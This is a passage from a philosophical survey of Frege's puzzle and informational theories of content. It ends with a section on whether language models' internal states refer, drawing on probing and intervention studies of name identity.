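The relationist objects that the new law does not depend on any particular sense. If Frederica had wanted "Lady Gaga" to be happy and had heard that "Lady Gaga" was unhappy, she would have tried to comfort her too. A separate law for each sense would miss what these cases have in common. The explanation requires only that the two senses be the same, and a relationist can state this directly by saying that the belief and the desire are coordinated. Content should be no finer than explanation requires, so it should include coordination but not senses.

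This is a good objection to anyone who believes in senses only because of cases like Frederica's, but some Fregeans have other reasons. A man who sees someone in a mirror about to be hit by a bus will behave differently if he realises "that's me". Perhaps this shows that it matters which way of thinking he uses, not just whether he uses the same one twice. Almotahari and Gray set such arguments aside. In *Minimal Fregeanism* (2022), Gray argues that an account of cognitive significance should combine relationist and Fregean elements, so the case against senses may not extend to every kind of thought.

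### Which explanations determine content

The rule that defeats this Fregean also seems to favour the relationist over the Russellian. To explain why Frederica does nothing in Case 2, we have to say that her belief and desire are not coordinated. If content must be as fine-grained as explanation requires, coordination should apparently be part of content.

Almotahari and Gray therefore qualify the rule. Not every true generalization is a good explanation. Pennies conduct electricity because they are metal, not because they are pennies. (They had used similar considerations against Fregeans in an earlier paper.) And we can't always use a good explanation to identify the kinds in a science. The generalization that albino ravens are white is true and explanatory, but albino ravens are not a species, because selection did not produce their whiteness in the way it produced the blackness of other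 ravens. Almotahari and Gray call this a mixed-level generalization because it combines a fact about species with a fact about genes.

They propose that the only explanations by beliefs and desires that determine content are those that rationalize what someone does. Such an explanation cites attitudes that gave the person a reason to do it, and shows why doing it had a good chance of getting her what she wanted. They count drawing inferences and having emotions as things people do. A rationalizing explanation can apply even when the action fails, as when Frederica phones Stefani to cheer her up, falsely believing that she is unhappy. If the belief were true and the call cheered Stefani up, its success would not be an accident.

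This is a common view of what beliefs and desires are for, and Almotahari and Gray quote Fregeans as well as Russellians in support of it. The qualification is important, though, because without it their rule would require them to include coordination in content.

### Why coordination is normal

They still have to show that Case 2 is abnormal, because the comparison with ravens does not establish this. Their argument is about how people acquire beliefs and desires that fit together.

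Most pairs of attitudes about a person do not suggest any action. For example, Frederica might believe that Stefani likes tulips and want her to become President. When someone's attitudes do fit together, it is usually because she has been finding things out. In Case 1, Frederica cares about Stefani's happiness, so she visits her and, using what she knows about where Stefani lives and how she usually talks, notices that something is wrong. Everything she uses, and what she learns, belongs to one coordinated body of information, which is why her discovery leads her to act. In Case 2, she hears about Lady Gaga on the radio. Her concern for Stefani played no part in her learning this, so her new belief fits her old desire only by luck.

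The argument is plausible, but it depends on a loose sense of "finding out", because people often learn about their friends by chance. If a neighbour happened to mention that Stefani was unhappy, Frederica would still phone, though she had made no inquiry. Almotahari and Gray partly allow for such cases by counting mere sensitivity to available evidence as a weak form of inquiry. Frederica probably phones because she connects the news with her other beliefs about Stefani, however it reaches her.

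They also argue that a *lack* of coordination never helps to rationalize anything. Suppose that in Case 2 Frederica also thinks Stefani is mean-spirited and likes hearing that celebrities are miserable. She may then call Stefani to tell her that Lady Gaga is unhappy. Her beliefs are about one woman, but that isn't part of her reason for calling. She would have done the same if the news had been about Miley Cyrus.

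So a relationist can describe two conditions that a Russellian psychology leaves out, but neither seems necessary for a rationalizing law. If two uncoordinated attitudes happen to be about the same thing, that fact gives the person no reason to do anything. Coordination, when it is present, can be an unstated background condition of the law, as normal genes are for the law about ravens. Almotahari and Gray conclude that reference is enough for rationalizing laws.

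### What Frederica did not realise

Frege cases are common, and people easily explain them by saying what someone did not realise. Heck imagines sitting in Harvard Square and watching people go by, some of whom may be colleagues Heck knows by name but not by sight. Failing to recognise them hardly seems like a breakdown in anyone's psychology.

That objection has less force against Almotahari and Gray than it had against Fodor. By "normal" they mean what happens when a mechanism works as it should, not what usually happens. Becoming an oak is normal for an acorn in this sense, even though few acorns do. But they need an account of how a mind's mechanisms *should* work. A naturalist who adopts their defence may therefore have to appeal to biological function or something like it, even if causal relations alone fix what thoughts refer to.

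Heck's more serious objection concerns changes over time. Fred reads in the newspaper that Mark Twain has died and isn't much affected. Later his grocer tells him that Sam Clemens has died, and Fred, who was fond of Clemens as a neighbour, is very upset. He doesn't know that Clemens was Twain. The obvious explanation is that Fred has just come to believe that Clemens is dead, but if content is only reference, he already believed that.

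Almotahari and Gray discuss a version, Case 3, in which Frederica first hears on the radio that Lady Gaga is unhappy and does nothing. Later she goes next door, learns that Stefani is unhappy, and tries to cheer her up. They distinguish two questions. To explain why she tried to cheer Stefani up, we give the same answer as in Case 1 and mention only what her attitudes refer to. To explain why she did so then and not earlier, we have to add that her second belief was coordinated with her desire and her first was not, which makes the explanation mixed-level, like one about albino ravens.

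Almotahari and Gray treat explanations of inaction in the same way. Critics such as Wakefield had pointed to generalizations about why people do *not* act, which a Russellian psychology cannot state. Almotahari and Gray think this supports their view, because such generalizations do not cite a reason for doing something. They say Wakefield's argument for including these generalizations in psychology assumes that whatever follows from a psychological law is itself a psychological law, which they find implausible.

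This reply gives the Russellian a consistent account of Frederica, which is much better than saying that nobody can explain what she does. It is less convincing when someone acts because she discovers an identity. Heck once saw a cat outside the window and realised after a minute or two that it was Joe, Heck's own indoor cat. Suppose someone in Heck's position goes out to fetch the cat. We would ordinarily say that she went because she realised the cat was hers, and this seems to show why her action was reasonable and likely to succeed. But the Russellian has to say that "That cat is Joe" has the same content as "Joe is Joe". Her discovery can then have changed only how her attitudes were connected, and so which of her existing reasons she could act on.

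Heck points out that such discoveries are part of recognising things, and so occur throughout human thought. The Russellian can still classify explanations that cite them as mixed-level, but these explanations do not look marginal to psychology in the way that facts about albino ravens are marginal to the study of ravens. Almotahari and Gray suggest that many ordinary belief reports are mixed-level too, with the words after "believes" giving the content and the context supplying something about how the person holds it. This would explain why we find Frederica's behaviour so easy to understand. It would also mean that everyday explanation, which Fodor had hoped to find a place for in science, often relies on more than content.

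Sassarini (2025), in *Frege Puzzles in Metaphysical Debates*, describes intensionalism, a still coarser view that identifies what a sentence expresses with the set of possible worlds where it is true. An intensionalist could extend Almotahari and Gray's rule by saying that the objects and properties in Russellian contents are also just part of the machinery. Almotahari and Gray do not object to such an argument in principle, but they doubt that an intensionalist could adopt their account of exceptions, because it depends on whether two attitudes are about the same object.

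The same point limits what an informational theorist can borrow from them. Dretske's definition of information does not distinguish between conditions that hold in the same possible worlds, so by itself it does not determine which objects a belief is about. To state a law like the one about Frederica, the theorist must also assume that beliefs have parts that refer to particular people, as Fodor's mental sentences were supposed to.

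## 2021–2026: Informational theories applied to language models

Philosophers have asked whether informational theories also apply to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model's internal states are vectors, or long lists of numbers, that a neural network computes from text. The network learns to compute them as it is trained on one task, predicting how a text continues.

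*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) describes how a language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a starting vector. The model then recalculates the vectors in a series of layers, taking the surrounding words into account, so "play" gets one vector in "the children play" and another in "theatrical play".

Coconuts cause people's thoughts about them through sight, touch and taste, but they can affect a text-only model only through what people have written about them. If content comes from causal relations to the world, it is unclear whether such a model's vectors could be about anything except text. Many recent models also process images, which gives them a more direct causal connection to some things.

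### A causal chain that runs through words

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, discusses a thought experiment that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020. Two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually answers in place of one of the speakers. It may reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it cannot connect the word with coconuts. Bender and Koller think a model trained only on text is in the same position.

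An informational theorist could answer that information travels along chains. By Dretske's xerox principle, if a vector carries the information that someone wrote "coconut", and the writing carries the information that there was a coconut, then the vector also carries the information that there was a coconut. Williams sees a large obstacle in the fact that people often write about things that are absent, in the future or made up. On Dretske's strict definition, the chain breaks because the word hardly ever makes it certain that there was a coconut. On Skyrms's looser definition, a signal only has to change a probability, so the vector could carry some information about coconuts. But it would also carry information about beaches and shampoo, and the theorist would have to explain why it means neither.

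Asymmetric dependence seems to imply that the vector means the word "coconut" rather than the fruit. If the word stopped producing the vector, coconuts would no longer influence it either, but if people renamed coconuts, the old word would still produce it. Fodor faced the same problem with patterns on the retina and replied that there is no single pattern. A defender could say the same about text, which can bring up coconuts in another language, with a spelling mistake or by description. But then there may again be no connection on which all the others depend.

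### Names and their sources

In 2021 Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever extended causal theories of reference to AI systems. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye 2025) reports Cappelen and Dever's principle that a system can refer to an object if that object is the dominant causal source of a set of information the system received in training. The system needs no intentions, and much of the information may be false.

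Suppose that all Lucy knows of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano comes from a web page that wrongly credits him with proving the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, who did prove it. She refers to Peano because he is the source of what she read, even though the description fits Gödel. Similarly, a language model could refer to Peano because he is the main source of what people have written using his name.

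This proposal handles individuals better than Fodor's theory does, because a particular person or planet can be a source of information even if there are no laws about it. But it does not help with Frege's puzzle, because Venus is the main source of what people have written about Hesperus and of what they have written about Phosphorus.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen defended a related view in 2024. The words in a model's training data already have a history of use in a community. If a person can refer to Peano just by picking up his name from people who use it, they argue, perhaps a model can too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply, following Kripke, that someone who picks up a name must also intend to use it for the same thing as the people they got it from. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to your pet aardvark, you are not referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen had already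 suggested that the necessary intention might be very slight, and that nobody has shown that models lack it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model's outputs have no meaning except what readers give them. If Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, whether she means the animal or the sports equipment depends on which she has in mind. They think all linguistic meaning requires some intention of this kind, and that nothing in a model's training or processing could amount to one. Their argument is mainly about public language, so an informational theorist can agree that speech gets its meaning from intentions and still ask how any internal state, including an intention, gets its content.

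Two of their objections also apply to internal states. One is that tokens do not match expressions. A model may process "Jackson" as "Ja", "ck" and "son", and it is unclear how these fragments could inherit the causal source of a name. The other is that many people can share a name. Millions of people are called Muhammad, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model has only one vector for the name, so the vector may have no dominant source. If its dominant source is a famous boxer, the model will refer to the boxer even when telling some other Muhammad his credit score.

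Both objections seem right about a model's starting vectors but not about the vectors it computes later. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, examined how five models process names in sentences. Llama-2 7B's vectors for Georgia the country and Georgia the American state overlapped at the start but were clearly separate eight layers later. Across many ambiguous names, the model's score for keeping different bearers separate rose from 0.38 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect. As for fragments, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, could regenerate whole multi-token names from a model's internal states, including names of things absent from its training. A causal theorist can therefore look for the source of the activity that a whole name produces in context.

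This does not help the man who wants his credit score. He may appear nowhere in the training data, in which case he cannot be the source of anything the model learned from it. To include him, the theorist would have to extend the principle to count information in the current conversation. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also point out that nearly everything has causes, and most effects do not represent them. A causal source may determine what a state refers to if the state represents something, but having one does not show that the state represents anything.

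### What training and structure could add

Theories based on function try to fill this gap. Language models did not evolve, but on Shea's account learning can also give internal states functions. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, recommend this approach to researchers who want to say what models represent, and criticise the "Platonic representation hypothesis" that Minyoung Huh and colleagues put forward in 2024. As models get larger, different ones increasingly treat the same inputs as similar, and Huh and colleagues suggested that this is because they are all approximating the same reality.

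Landau and Keren answer with Fodor's disjunction problem. Even if two models organise their vectors alike, this does not determine what the vectors mean or when one of them is in error. They also cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who showed that chance agreement grows with model size. Correcting for this removed much of the reported agreement, though some agreement on smaller-scale structure remained.

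However, training may not give the vectors functions that involve the world, because it rewards predicting text. A vector that tracks where cities are is useful only because it helps predict what people write about cities. Shea's rule selects the correlation that explains success without relying on a further one, so under that rule the vector seems to represent text rather than cities. This would change if people later trained the model by rewarding true answers about geography, since the location of the cities would then help explain which answers earned the reward.

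Others look for a match between the structure of a model's states and the structure of the world. Williams compares this with the place cells in a rat's brain, each of which is active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, so the connections between them work like a map, which the rat may use to find a short route. Language models have some structure of this kind. Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that words for similar colours produced similar vectors in three models, to a modest but statistically significant degree. Gurnee and Tegmark found that, along certain dimensions, a model's activity for historical events followed the order in which they happened.

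Williams warns that such matches are easy to find, because almost any structure matches many others in some way. A match gives states content only if the system uses it and this use explains why the system succeeds at some task. How people use colour words also reflects how similar the colours are. So a model's vectors may match the colours only because they match the use of the words, and the match with the words, rather than the match with the colours, may explain the model's predictions. Williams thinks it is still an open question whether text-only models use any match with the world itself.

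Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that meaning could also lie in relations among the words, without requiring a match with anything outside. Like other appeals to inferential role, this approach is most promising for logical words. Perhaps a model's "and" means *and* if the model follows the usual pattern of inferences with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern with high and low voltages. They say the pattern amounts to conjunction only if the items that "and" joins already stand for something that can be true or false.

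### Reading a feature and changing it

Researchers often study what a model represents by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a feature from the model's vectors. A successful probe shows that the vectors carry information about the feature, but such information is easy to find. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical categories, which may succeed only because the vectors identify particular words that are associated with those categories. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) points out that the information may also have been in the input already.

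A network may not use the information that a vector carries. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested vision models that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the number of objects from certain vectors, but replacing those vectors did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, replacing vectors changed the answer, although probes could read little about the number from them.

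Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives a definition that takes this into account. On his account, a state represents a feature if it meets four conditions. It carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, using it enables the system to behave reliably in ways related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in producing that behaviour. His measure of information is

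I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains given Y. For example, if a yes-or-no question is evenly balanced, a state that always makes one of the answers 80 per cent likely carries about 0.28 bits. Any amount above zero meets the condition, which is why the other three matter. (Yetman does not say whether the features that models represent belong to the world or only to text.)

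Researchers test the causal conditions by intervening on the network. They can set part of it to the value it would have had on a different input and then let the computation continue, as Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) explain in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Researchers cannot do this as precisely in a human brain.

In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026) used both methods on a task closely related to Frege's puzzle. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, two names and asked whether they belonged to the same person. They used 601 pairs from the public database Wikidata, each combining a person's usual name with an alias, birth name, pseudonym or nickname. They also paired each person with someone else, usually of the same occupation, such as Lady Gaga with Reese Witherspoon. Each name appeared in both the Latin alphabet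 and Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi.

When the question was in Marathi, Qwen recognised 35.1 per cent of the matching pairs if both names were in Latin script, but only 8.5 per cent if both were in Devanagari. It correctly rejected over 99 per cent of the non-matching pairs in both scripts. Gopal and colleagues then trained a probe on vectors from Latin-script names and tested it on vectors from Devanagari names, using 120 pairs kept out of its training. The probe scored 0.933 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, while Qwen's own answers scored 0.525.

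A classifier that used only the names' spelling also scored 0.933, so that score doesn't establish that Qwen represents the two names as belonging to one person and fails to report this. Gopal and colleagues made the task harder by choosing non-matching names that looked more alike. A probe then scored 0.908 and the spelling classifier 0.796, so the vectors carry more than these simple facts about spelling. They may still reflect subtler patterns of spelling, or how familiar the names are, rather than who has which name.

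In the intervention, Gopal and colleagues ran Qwen on Devanagari names and copied in activity from a run on Latin-script names, at the position of the second name. They measured how far this shifted the model's preference from no towards yes, for pairs that it got right only in Latin script:

| What they copied | Shift, Marathi question (12 pairs) | Shift, English question (24 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
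| The whole vector | 2.54 | 4.90 |
| The part along a direction that strongly affects the answer | 1.30 | 2.65 |
| The part that the probe reads | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| A random part | −0.01 | 0.05 |

Copying the part that the probe reads had no more effect than copying a random part, so the probe's success does not show that Qwen uses what the probe reads. Gopal and colleagues note that the failed intervention does not rule out such use either. The probe learned from Latin-script names and still worked on Devanagari ones, so the two runs may already have been alike in the part it reads, and copying that part would then change very little.

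Successful interventions can also be misleading. Adding the same set of vectors to Qwen's activity for every pair of names raised its recognition of new matching pairs from 6.5 to 33.5 per cent, while it still rejected 98.5 per cent of non-matching pairs. But lowering the threshold for answering yes raised recognition to 31.2 per cent, with about as few errors. The vectors therefore seem mostly to have made Qwen more likely to answer yes, not better at identifying which names referred to the same person.

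### Two names for one thing in a language model

*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (Wu, Merrill and colleagues, 2022) studied belief reports using GPT-2-XL and BERT-large, which are tiny by today's standards. It tested whether a probe could detect from a model's vectors if two sentences were equivalent. "He speaks Lao" is equivalent to "He speaks the official language of Laos", but "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" is not equivalent to "She wants to meet the first person in space", because she may not know that Gagarin was the first.

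The probes scored 100 per cent on simple sentences like these, but they could have done this just by detecting verbs such as "wants". Wu and colleagues therefore joined the two kinds of sentence, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin", and changed only one of the two expressions. To answer correctly, a probe now had to use information about which verb governed the changed expression. Accuracy fell to 50.4 per cent for GPT-2-XL and 51.0 per cent for BERT-large, close to chance.

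This is weak evidence about current models, and a failed probe does not prove the information is missing. The test also did not include the hardest form of Frege's puzzle, which involves two names for one thing. Wu and colleagues paired names with descriptions, partly because pairs of names are harder for standard theories of meaning to handle. Gagarin might not have been the first person in space, so even Dretske's theory can distinguish those two sentences. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports interventions on newer models that had to distinguish an object's real colour from the colour a character believed it to be, but these tests do not involve two names for one thing either.

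Sakata and colleagues compared different names for the same thing. The five models they tested scored between 0.66 and 0.8 for grouping such names together and keeping other things apart. The models did worse when the names looked very different. Llama-2 7B scored only about 0.5 on cases like Saski Baskonia, a Spanish basketball team once known as Taugrés. To get these scores, the researchers picked out the vector dimensions that best separate things whose identity they already knew. Word vectors that ignore context scored much lower with the same method, so the method does not explain the whole result. However, the scores do not show that the models themselves use those dimensions.

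Experiments like these could still tell us about modes of presentation. Fodor said that the astronomer has two mental symbols for Venus, but nobody could observe them. In a network, researchers can check whether the activity for two names leads to the same later processing. If a model uses what it learned about Saski Baskonia when the prompt contains that name but not when it contains "Taugrés", it has something like two modes of presentation of one team. The effect of script in Qwen resembles Kripke's case of Pierre, who does not connect "London" with "Londres".

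A model's yes or no answers are a poor guide to this. When Gopal and colleagues asked in Marathi, another model they tested, Gemma-2-2b, accepted 91.8 per cent of the matching Devanagari pairs but also about three-quarters of the non-matching ones, so it was mostly just saying yes. It is also unclear what would count as a symbol in such a network, since the vector for a name changes from sentence to sentence, and two vectors can be more or less alike. We would have to look at how the rest of the network treats two vectors to decide whether they count as the same symbol. Bilgrami had argued that Fodor would have to count mental symbols in a similar way.

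Even a complete account of which names a model links would not settle what its states refer to. A model may link the names of two people whom many writers have confused, or fail to link two names for one person because no text in its training data connects them. *A Type Theory of Sense* (2026), a formal proposal with no experiments, assigns a model one state for thinking of Venus as Hesperus and another for thinking of it as Phosphorus. It identifies the reference of each state with the class of states equivalent to it. This describes how the states group together, but something else has to connect that class to the planet.

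Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community that speaks English\*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its members produced text with the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on that text would plausibly end up with the same vectors as a model trained on English, and would link the same names. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that language models do not respond to meaning. An informational theorist can instead treat the two models as another pair of Twin Earth duplicates, whose states refer to different things because the causal chains that produced their training text began with different things. But then no probe or intervention could reveal what either model refers to, because the two networks would be internally identical.
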